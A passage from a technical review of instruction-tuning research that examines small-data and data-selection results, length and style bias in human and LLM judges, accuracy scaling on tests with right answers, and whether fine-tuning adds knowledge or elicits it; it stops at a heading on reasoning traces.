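In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected examples by length alone. They trained Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model won 46.3% of comparisons against a model trained on LIMA's examples and lost 28.3%. It also beat a model trained on "AlpaGasus-1k", the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT graded highest. Most of the longest examples had a grade of only 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have discarded them.

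The advantage was less consistent on AlpacaEval 2.0, which reports how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo:

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 2.7% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| AlpaGasus-1k | 2.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| LIMA | 2.7% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 longest | 3.2% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 longest, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 6.0% | 11.7% | 8.4% |

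Zhao and colleagues checked whether the judges' preference for longer answers alone explained the gain. It probably doesn't explain the gain over LIMA, because the two models' answers were about equally long. The last row of the table is further evidence that length isn't the only factor, since rewriting the training responses nearly doubled the 7B model's win rate while its answers became slightly shorter.

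The models trained on all of Alpaca and on AlpaGasus-1k wrote much shorter answers than the model trained on the longest responses, so the researchers matched the lengths. In one test, they stopped the first two models from ending an answer before 150 tokens, and both models still lost. This control is harsh because a model that has finished its answer can only add padding. In a fairer test with Mistral 7B, the researchers changed the prompts to ask for more or fewer words. The longest-response model still won, though its answers averaged 184 tokens and the full-Alpaca model's averaged 197.

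People agreed with the judges, preferring the longest-response model to the full-Alpaca model in 71% of 425 comparisons. They were told to ignore length, though it is hard to ignore the extra detail that comes with it. On benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the longest-response model scored about one point above the untuned base model, so the style had not reduced its measured knowledge. Together, the checks make it unlikely that the judges were judging only by length. They don't explain why long examples work, which Zhao and colleagues say remains unclear.

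### Random selection from large pools

These methods mostly chose from datasets of 50,000 to 300,000 examples. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested several of them on two larger datasets: OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million examples from 16 sources, and a collection of over 440,000 real English conversations with ChatGPT. Most of the methods, including IFD, did not significantly outperform random selection. Variety mattered more than quality scores in these mixed pools, and selecting by length was one of the few rules that helped reliably, especially with Llama 3 8B. Xia and colleagues left out methods that rely on a stronger outside model because of the cost, so they did not directly test AlpaGasus or DEITA.

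In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected 10,000 examples at a time from pools of up to 5.8 million, trained Llama 2 7B on each selection and averaged the scores on seven tests. Random selection balanced across sources averaged 41.1, and IFD averaged only 35.8. The scores on individual tests explain much of the earlier disagreement. IFD scored 44.6 on AlpacaEval, where random selection scored 29.0, but 46.6 on the reading-comprehension test SQuAD, where random selection scored 78.0. IFD is therefore a reasonable way to choose data for open-ended writing, but not for short factual answers.

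One method, RDS+, consistently beat random selection. It starts from a few dozen to a few hundred sample questions of the kind the developer cares about, and picks the training examples whose representations inside the model are most similar to those of the questions. It averaged 50.5 when Ivison and colleagues chose a separate set for each test. When they chose a single set of hundreds of thousands to millions of examples for all the tests, it led random selection by about two points. RDS+ uses information about the test that the other rules lack, so its success is stronger evidence that matching data to a purpose helps than that some examples are good in general.

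*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a control experiment to separate the effects of data quality and quantity. From a pool of 62,562 examples of worked reasoning, its researchers predicted that the best-structured quarter would beat a random quarter by more than two points. The selected quarter averaged 69.5, the random quarter 69.0 and the whole pool 69.5. The scoring rule added almost nothing, and three quarters of the data was unnecessary. This supports the small-data claim in a modest form, since a quarter of this pool is still more than 15,000 examples.

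### One hundred examples

In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) cut the number of examples to 100. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Their method ranks the features by how strongly and consistently they activate across the dataset, and chooses the examples that most strongly activate the top five. They trained Qwen 3 8B on a cleaned copy of Alpaca and tested it on AlpacaEval and standard benchmarks.

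| Training data | AlpacaEval | Benchmarks | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 12.16 | 42.58 | 18.92 |
| 100 random examples | 12.00 | 40.80 | 18.55 |
| 100 chosen by feature | 13.66 | 41.17 | 20.51 |

Training on the 100 chosen examples gave a higher combined score than training on the full dataset, but a lower benchmark score. The combined score is a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower of two numbers. Near these values, one point on AlpacaEval changes the combined score about nine times as much as one point on the benchmarks. With a plain average, the subset and the full dataset would be practically equal, at 27.4 each. The subset's lead on AlpacaEval is also small, equivalent to four or five of the 300 prompts, and two older selection methods did better in the same test.

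The random 100 examples are better evidence of how much data is needed. They nearly matched the full dataset on AlpacaEval, and that can't be due to selection. They scored almost two points lower on the benchmarks, so the rest of Alpaca still helped there. With Llama 3.1 8B and a different dataset, UltraChat, the random 100 scored zero on AlpacaEval and the full dataset only 0.31%, too low for a useful comparison. The untuned Qwen 3, like Qwen2.5, may already behave much like an assistant, so it may have had very little left to learn from the 100 examples. The main results include no score for the untuned model, so they can't rule this out.

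## Length and style bias in the judging

Most of the evidence that small instruction datasets work comes from human or machine judges who read two answers and pick the better one. If tuning mainly teaches style, a judge who is easily swayed by style will report a large improvement even when the answers are no more accurate. A high win rate might therefore show only that a model can learn to sound like a good assistant from few examples.

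### Copying ChatGPT

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), released in the same month as LIMA, tested whether open models could catch up with ChatGPT by training on its answers. The researchers collected about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA 7B and 13B on subsets of this mixture ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

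About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better. Like LIMA's headline numbers, this figure includes ties. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends but favoured ChatGPT slightly more. The researchers had removed coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't reliably check the answers.

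Training on the mixture did not raise the base model's scores on tests with right answers (MMLU, the programming problems in HumanEval and the factual questions in Natural Questions), and some scores fell. More imitation data didn't help, but a larger base model improved both the test scores and the ratings.

Gudibande and colleagues also tried training only on a narrower dataset of 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs, which they had ChatGPT write in the style of Natural Questions.

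| Training data | LLaMA 7B, Natural Questions | LLaMA 13B, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT mixture | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual pairs | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow dataset closed 7 of the 11 points between the 13B base model and ChatGPT. Some of this gain probably comes from format, because the test uses exact matching, which penalizes a correct answer in the wrong form. The researchers attribute the losses to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks, so the drop from 20 to 15 doesn't prove that the model forgot anything. The 6,000 pairs are also unlikely to have contained many of the test's answers, so the gain looks more like elicitation than new knowledge.

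The imitation models copied ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base LLaMA model also used one only 13% of the time. This rose to 50% after training on 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The models learned tone faster. GPT-4 described 57% of the base model's outputs as authoritative, and 99% after training on 20 million tokens. In one example, the imitation model answered a question about reinforcement learning algorithms with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

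Gudibande and colleagues concluded that pretraining is the main source of a model's abilities and that fine-tuning is a light method for getting the model to use knowledge from pretraining. This supports the knowledge claim, but their results weaken the human evidence behind the small-data claim, because crowd workers rated the imitation models nearly equal to ChatGPT while the tests found a wide gap. The study is from 2023 and used only simple fine-tuning, and the researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT's training data may have included some test questions. That could inflate the gap to ChatGPT, but it wouldn't explain why the imitation models failed to improve on their base models.

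### Changing errors and length separately

Real answers differ in many ways at once, so Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, controlled the differences. They had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length (about 100 or 50 words), the number and severity of factual errors, and the quality of the English. They checked the answers by hand and edited those that didn't follow the instructions. Crowd workers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 (Anthropic's model at the time) judged 5,280 pairs, and 20 better-qualified annotators judged 200 of them.

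The researchers turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. If one kind of answer is rated d points above another, its expected score against the other is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a tie counts as half a win.

| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| About three minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
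| About three major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Grammatical mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

GPT-4 rated long answers with three minor errors 110 points above short correct ones, which gives the long answers an expected score of about 65% against the short ones. It penalized major errors, but it penalized bad grammar more. The crowd workers hardly seemed to check facts. Against a long answer with three major errors, a correct answer of the same length had an expected score of only 59%, and a correct short answer had 42%.

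Preferring the longer answer is sometimes reasonable. A hundred words on dealing with stress can hold more advice than fifty, and the instructions for GPT-4 and Claude-1 listed level of detail as a criterion. When Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 about accuracy alone, it rated the short correct answers well above the long ones with minor errors (scores of 1158 and 993). So GPT-4 could often detect the errors but gave them little weight in an overall verdict. Asking crowd workers about accuracy alone didn't help much.

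A year later, in *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on a newer benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. They took the answers of the best model they had tested, changed all of them in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. The model's score fell by 13% when they changed one important fact in every answer, by 63% when they compressed the answers but kept the factual claims, and by 96% when they rewrote the answers in a sarcastic tone.

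Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to rate correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style separately before giving an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. The style correlation is weaker evidence of style bias than it looks, because the judge gave all the ratings in one reply and may have adjusted its style rating to match its overall verdict. The rewriting experiment doesn't have that problem, but it used a single benchmark and a small judge.

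### Taking length out of a win rate

AlpacaEval, the source of several win rates in studies of data selection, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. Its designers originally did not correct for length because people preferred longer answers about as much as the automated judge did, but developers could exploit this preference. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when told to give as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% of the time when told to be concise.

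Their correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

P(model wins) = logistic(m + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + g)

Here logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), m is the model's overall advantage over the baseline, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts correlate with length for this model. Because tanh flattens out for large values, the thousandth extra word counts for less than the hundredth. The last term, g, accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the equation, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

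Suppose m = −0.4, φ = 1 and g = 0, and a model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the raw win rate is logistic(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Without the length term, it's logistic(−0.4), or 40%. The model's apparent lead over the baseline is therefore due entirely to the judge's preference for longer answers.

Correcting for length often changed win rates substantially on the March 2024 leaderboard. One fine-tuned version of Mistral, whose answers averaged 28% longer than the baseline's, dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. An older GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half the baseline's length, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was told to be concise or detailed. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a large public ranking based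 on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The method can't separate padding from content. If a model's longer answers win because they are more complete, the regression attributes some of that quality to length and removes it. Dubois and colleagues found an extreme case when they tried to cheat their own metric by cutting GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where the original was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and estimated 25.9% at equal length. A penalty that keeps φ small brought this down to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. Length control therefore gives a useful estimate of how a model would do at equal length, but the corrected number isn't simply the model's true quality.

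### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Using Chatbot Arena as the standard also assumes that its voters judge well. Visitors to the site send a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS, the group that ran it, normally ranked models with a Bradley-Terry regression, which gives each model a strength and predicts votes from the difference in strengths. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the regression: the answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, (A − B)/(A + B), so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a much bigger difference than 500 against 520.

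Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. If the features were scaled to a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. This advantage is modest, but many models were close together. With all four features controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and the top two models kept their places.

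LMSYS pointed out that the analysis is observational and has the same weakness as length-controlled AlpacaEval, because something that makes an answer longer, such as step-by-step reasoning, may also make it better. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the controls to emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds, after newer models became more emotionally expressive.

### Are current judges better?

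Several studies from 2026 measured these biases again and got conflicting results. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers that should have tied. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In another set, the two answers had identical content, but one used markdown, a code for headings, lists and bold text. A score of zero means the judge had no preference, and +1 means it always chose the longer or formatted answer.

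| Judge | Preference for the longer version | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Two people who compared 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. The samples are small, but the judges' preference for markdown is hard to dismiss. When Soumik cut answers short so that the longer answer in each pair was more complete, all five judges usually chose the longer one.

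Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found much less length bias. They tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 2,391 comparisons and found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict, too small to distinguish from zero. But they didn't hold quality constant, so a preference for padding could go undetected if the longer answers in the sample were often worse. All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21, and the three that preferred longer versions in Soumik's test showed almost no length bias here. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.0025, compared with a preference of +0.40 in Soumik's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.0009 compared with +0.24, and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.0011 compared with +0.44. The low correlations may therefore be due more to the measure than to the judges.

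The newest evidence also suggests that length bias persists. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) found verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 language models it tested as judges, although the once-common bias toward answers in a particular position had almost disappeared. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports that judges of scientific ideas respond to how an idea is written as well as what it proposes.

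### Which small-data results depend on the judges

LIMA's main comparisons rest entirely on preferences. Its win over Alpaca 65B is the most exposed to length bias, because LIMA's training answers averaged nearly 700 tokens, far longer than Alpaca's. Controlling for length tends to help models trained on all of Alpaca. In Dubois and colleagues' results, it raised the original Alpaca 7B's win rate from 2.6% to 5.9%. LIMA might still have won a corrected comparison, but the size of its lead is not a reliable measure of the difference in quality. The grades that stayed flat from 2,000 to 32,000 training examples also came from a judge, ChatGPT.

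The same doubt applies to claims that a selected subset beats the full dataset. Judges preferred AlpaGasus and the 7B model trained on data selected by instruction-following difficulty to their full-data counterparts, but neither did better on MMLU. DEITA's main result also depends on GPT-4's grades. The evidence for training on the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses is stronger because it includes length-matched tests, though these don't control for judges' other style preferences.

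Jha and colleagues' small random samples and the random quarter of a pool of worked reasoning examples both held up on tests with known correct answers, which don't require a preference judge. These results therefore still support the small-data claim for those tests.

Feuer and colleagues' benchmark, SOS-Bench, combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with right answers. The size of the fine-tuning dataset and the variety of its prompts best predicted the scores, a result the researchers present as contradicting LIMA. Arena-Hard-Auto was the only measure that didn't follow this pattern. Scores improved most with size on instruction following, the skill that instruction tuning is supposed to teach, which counts against the small-data claim. However, the datasets differed in more than size, and the Llama 3 8B models that Feuer and colleagues trained themselves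 got at most two passes through the data. Smaller datasets therefore also meant fewer weight updates, so at least some of the apparent benefit of size could come from undertraining on the smaller datasets, a problem Moon and colleagues found in other small-data studies.

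## Tests with right answers: accuracy against number of examples

Preference judges can miss wrong answers, so Raghavendra and colleagues used tests where each answer is either right or wrong. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for one skill at a time, and measured how much that skill improved. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may gain less from this tuning.

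### Accuracy kept rising

The researchers used four tests. GSM8K has school math word problems, with about 7,500 training examples. SubQA has questions that need two facts in a row, such as which government post a film's lead actress later held, with 2,700 training examples. HumanEval+ tests programming, and the researchers used 10,000 training examples for it. IFEval checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, such as a word limit. They tried two training sets for IFEval: 5,000 examples from Conifer, whose prompts have many such constraints, and 15,000 everyday requests from Dolly.

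They trained separate models on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or as many as the dataset had, with three passes through the data each time. Accuracy generally rose with more data, and they fitted this curve to it:

P = a × D^(1/b)

P is the accuracy in percent and D is the number of examples. The constants a and b depend on the model and task, and a larger b means a flatter curve. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives 19.47 × 1,000^(1/7.66) = 48.0%, close to the measured 46.5%. Doubling the data multiplies the accuracy by 2^(1/7.66), or 1.095, so 2,000 examples should give about 52.5%.

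The other values below also come from the published constants for Llama 3 8B.

| Test | Fitted accuracy, 100 examples | Fitted accuracy, 1,000 examples | Relative gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.5% | 48.0% | 9.5% |
| SubQA | 20.9% | 28.1% | 9.3% |
| IFEval, trained on Conifer | 45.7% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| IFEval, trained on Dolly | 38.5% | 42.9% | 3.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 33.0% | 36.4% | 3.0% |

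The results support the small-data claim poorly on math and fairly well on programming, where ten times as much data adds only three or four points. The SubQA figures are rough because the test has only 100 questions and the measured accuracy with 1,000 examples was 36%, well above the fitted 28%.

Accuracy can't follow a power law forever, because it can't exceed 100%. On GSM8K, the formula multiplies accuracy by 1.35 for every tenfold increase in data. That adds 12.5 points between 100 and 1,000 examples and 16.8 points between 1,000 and 10,000, and predicted accuracy passes 100% at about 280,000 examples. The real curve must flatten before then, but five or six dataset sizes are too few to show where. The fit is good evidence that accuracy was still rising within the range tested, but it provides little evidence about larger datasets.

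Some of the rise in accuracy may come from longer training. Raghavendra and colleagues used small batches for small datasets, which helped, but training on 100 examples still involved only 150 weight updates, compared with about 1,400 for the full GSM8K set. Accuracy on the smallest datasets may therefore be too low because the models were undertrained, the problem Moon and colleagues found in other small-data studies.

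The choice of base model mattered more than the amount of data. According to the fitted curves, Llama 3 8B scores 35.5% on GSM8K with 100 examples, while Llama 2 7B scores 21.5% with all 7,500. This supports the knowledge claim, provided that Llama 3 hadn't seen the test questions in pretraining. To check, the researchers tested the Llama 3 models on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems, and found a similar trend.

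### What the extra examples improved

Raghavendra and colleagues then had GPT-4o check every wrong answer from Llama 3 models trained on no examples, 100, 1,000 or the full dataset. It checked separately for format errors and reasoning errors, and for math it also checked the arithmetic. The required format was a series of smaller questions with their answers, followed by the final answer.

Format errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and then changed little, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the dataset grew. The researchers also report that the total number of mistakes correlates more strongly with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98 for math) than with format errors (0.93), but this adds little because they tested only four dataset sizes. The error counts are more convincing evidence that a model that has learned to lay out its working correctly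 after 100 examples can still improve a lot with the next few thousand.

They also compared LIMA's 1,000 examples with 1,000 examples from each task, again using Llama 3 8B. The model trained on LIMA's data scored 14.7% on GSM8K, and the one trained on GSM8K problems scored 46.5%. On SubQA the scores were 21% and 36%. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' GSM8K answers, using the judging prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred those of the less accurate LIMA-trained model in 84.4% of cases. On SubQA its preference agreed with the accuracy scores. It preferred the task-trained model 57% of the time and the LIMA-trained model 20%.

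Like Jha and colleagues' results, this comparison shows that the examples need to resemble the test. Both models were trained on 1,000 examples, so it isn't evidence that 1,000 are too few. Raghavendra and colleagues didn't sort the LIMA-trained model's mistakes by type, so some of its low score could still be due to format.

### Teaching a model recent news

To test the knowledge claim directly, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends. For each event in this set, Facts100, they wrote a direct question and a two-step question. One direct question asks which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the two-step version asks who that artist's father is.

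They used the base model and a "reasoning-tuned" version, which they had trained on SubQA-style questions with no news from after the cutoff. They gave each model the new facts either by fine-tuning it on the direct questions and answers or by putting the relevant event in the prompt.

| Model and source of the new facts | Direct questions correct | Two-step questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no new facts | 8% | 12% |
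| Reasoning-tuned model, no new facts | 32% | 27% |
| Base model, fine-tuned on the facts | 65% | 37% |
| Reasoning-tuned model, fine-tuned on the facts | 81% | 55% |
| Base model, event in the prompt | 49% | 34% |
| Reasoning-tuned model, event in the prompt | 86% | 71% |

Fine-tuning clearly added facts. The direct questions were in the training data, so scores on them mainly measure memorization, but the two-step questions were not, and fine-tuning tripled the base model's score on them. The knowledge claim is therefore false if it means that tuning can't add any facts. The result is still consistent with Zhou and colleagues' wording, that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, because 100 facts are a tiny addition to what a base model contains.

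These results give only weak support to Raghavendra and colleagues' claim that reasoning training helps a model learn new facts through fine-tuning. The reasoning-tuned model finished 18 points ahead on the two-step questions but had started 15 points ahead, so the two models gained nearly the same amount. When the prompt included the event, the reasoning-tuned model gained 44 points and the base model 22. This is much better evidence that the training helped the model *use* new information.

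In the first two rows of the table, reasoning training raised the score on direct questions from 8% to 32% without adding any recent news. The base model must already have been able to produce some of these answers, either by guessing well or because its pretraining data contained them after all. Its initial 8% therefore underestimates what it could do.

### The cost of unfamiliar facts

Adding facts by fine-tuning can damage what a model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using short factual questions and PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. They first collected 170 answers to each question from the base model, using ten prompts with different worked examples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was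 correct, which was the case for 36% of the facts.

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had memorized the whole training set but answered new questions less accurately. When half the training facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8%.

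A simple linear formula described the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all training examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all training examples)

Learning a set of only known facts raises accuracy by 7.3 points, while learning a set of only unknown facts lowers it by 8.3. The harm was greatest for a model trained only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on questions that the base model had always answered correctly dropped from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. The harm also spread to kinds of question that weren't in the training data. A later paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), describes a possible mechanism in which a newly learned answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts.

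Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered was then 61.8%, and it didn't fall with longer training. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so while it gave fewer false answers, it also gave fewer correct ones (about 36% of all questions, compared with 43% without the replacement).

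Gekhman and colleagues think their findings support the knowledge claim but not the style claim. Training on facts that the base model always got right gave 40.5% accuracy, while training on facts it only sometimes got right gave 43.6%. The format was the same in both cases, so the choice of facts affected how well the model used its existing knowledge. They tested only one model, which is now old, on very short answers.

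### Training on a model's own mistakes

Ordinary instruction data mixes facts with a manner of answering. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Learning or Self-aligning?*. They took multiple-choice questions on medicine, history, engineering and law that a base model got wrong. One training set paired these questions with the correct answers, and another paired them with the model's own wrong answers, which taught it no new facts. Llama 2 and Mistral models scored 5 to 10 points higher on average after training on the wrong answers than after training on the correct ones. On history questions from MMLU, Llama 2 7B scored 31% after training on the correct answers and 46% after training on its own mistakes. It scored 54% after training on other questions that it could already answer.

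Ren and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning is mainly "self-aligning", meaning that it connects requests to knowledge the model already has. But training on the correct answers may have done harm for another reason. The model's first choice was wrong on every question in that training set, so the model may have learned to avoid its first choice. That would explain why it scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and why a mixture of correct answers and the model's own mistakes usually worked better than either alone.

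Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, found a different drawback. Human experts examined 1,000 hallucinated phrases from models whose weights were all tuned, and traced 87% of them to training examples about similar concepts. One model's answer to a question about the largest and shortest English words included material from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. For models tuned with LoRA, the experts could trace only 13.9% of 500 phrases to such examples.

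When Ghosh and colleagues trained with LoRA, increasing the data from 1,000 general-purpose instructions to 52,000 or 326,000 barely changed GPT-4's ratings of the answers, including for factual accuracy. This seems to contradict Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that accuracy rose with more examples, but the two studies used different kinds of training data. Ghosh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to data for a specific skill, such as step-by-step math. They also used the same learning rate for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, although LoRA usually needs a higher one. Their LoRA models may have stayed close to the base model partly because the learning rate was too low to change them much.

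### Examples that fine-tuning doesn't teach

A model can also fail to learn some of its training examples. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, tuned Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo 2 models until the loss stopped improving, then tested them on their own training data. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question and counted it as unlearned if the model chose the right answer in fewer than 20% of repeated attempts. On average, 15.3% of the examples in ten datasets were unlearned.

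The researchers identified five causes: facts missing from the base model, conflicts with what it had learned in pretraining, contradictions within the tuning data, forgetting of earlier examples, and too little training on difficult ones. To test the first, they collected about 20 documents on each entity with missing facts, continued pretraining on a mixture that included these documents, and repeated the fine-tuning. Accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests rose by 9 to 14 points, while extra passes of fine-tuning alone helped only slightly.

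This fits the view that teaching a model new knowledge takes something closer to pretraining than to a few question-and-answer pairs. In the Facts100 experiment, however, continued pretraining did worse than fine-tuning, with the base model answering only 35% of direct questions and 16% of two-step ones. The amount of text may explain the difference, because Raghavendra and colleagues trained on the events alone, not on many documents about each one. The 15.3% figure also calls for caution, because choosing between options is a different task from writing an answer. A model may fail the multiple-choice version of an example it has learned to answer in its own words.

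### Better elicitation or a new ability?

Supporters of the hypothesis can accept that accuracy rises with more data and still say that tuning adds no new ability. Perhaps Llama 3 could already solve the extra GSM8K problems, and more examples only made it do so more reliably. Vergara-Browne and colleagues defend a version of this view, in which pretraining makes high scores reachable and later training makes them much easier to reach. Any such claim has to specify a target score. Supporters can defend the knowledge claim this way, but not the small-data claim, since the improvement still took thousands of examples.

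The training method doesn't show whether tuning added an ability or drew out an existing one either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can teach a model behavior it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only strengthen behavior it already had. A rising accuracy curve is compatible with both explanations. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can get the same score before tuning, and that both can improve with more data.

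They propose measuring how much useful information the model takes from its training data. For each training example, they record the loss just before the model trains on it, subtract the final model's average loss on test examples, and add up the differences:

excess description length = sum over examples of (loss before training on the example − final test loss)

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 4 bits per answer and end with 1 bit. The first improves fully after a single example, so it has absorbed 4 − 1 = 3 bits. The second doesn't improve until it has seen 100 examples, so it has absorbed 100 × 3 = 300 bits. The first looks like elicitation because it needed so little information, while the second looks like teaching. If the training answers are random, the measure is zero on average, even if the model memorizes them all. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the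 part of the response that contains the answer, because models learn the format quickly, which can hide slower progress on the task. Their examples are toy models, and training a real language model may well mix the two patterns.

A more direct experiment would apply Gekhman and colleagues' method to math. Researchers would use several prompts with worked examples to collect a few hundred attempts at each test problem from the base model, then separate the problems it sometimes solves from those it never solves. They would then tune it on increasing amounts of data and see which group improved. Gains only on the problems it sometimes solved would point to elicitation, while large gains on the others would suggest a new ability. Gekhman and colleagues' results for facts clearly pointed to elicitation. After they tuned PaLM 2-S on a natural mix of known and unknown facts, it correctly answered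 98% of the test questions that the base model had always got right, and 1.8% of those it had never got right.

Math might be different, because a method learned from one problem can help with another, while learning one town's location doesn't help with the next. Raghavendra and colleagues tested their base models without worked examples in the prompt, so their curves can't separate the two groups. The experiment would have to check the working as well as the final answer, since a model may reach the right number by luck in several hundred attempts.

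## Reasoning from about a thousand worked solutions

Competition math is a hard test of the superficial alignment hypothesis because the right format can't supply the answer to an olympiad problem. The model has to find a method, carry it through many steps and catch its own mistakes. Even so, two groups reported in early 2025 that fine-tuning on 1,000 or fewer worked solutions produced large gains, and both thought the ability had come from pretraining.

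The solutions were mostly *traces*, the long working that a reasoning model writes before its final answer, including false starts and checks. The main test was AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American exam for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing almost never succeeds.

### s1: 1,000 traces from Gemini

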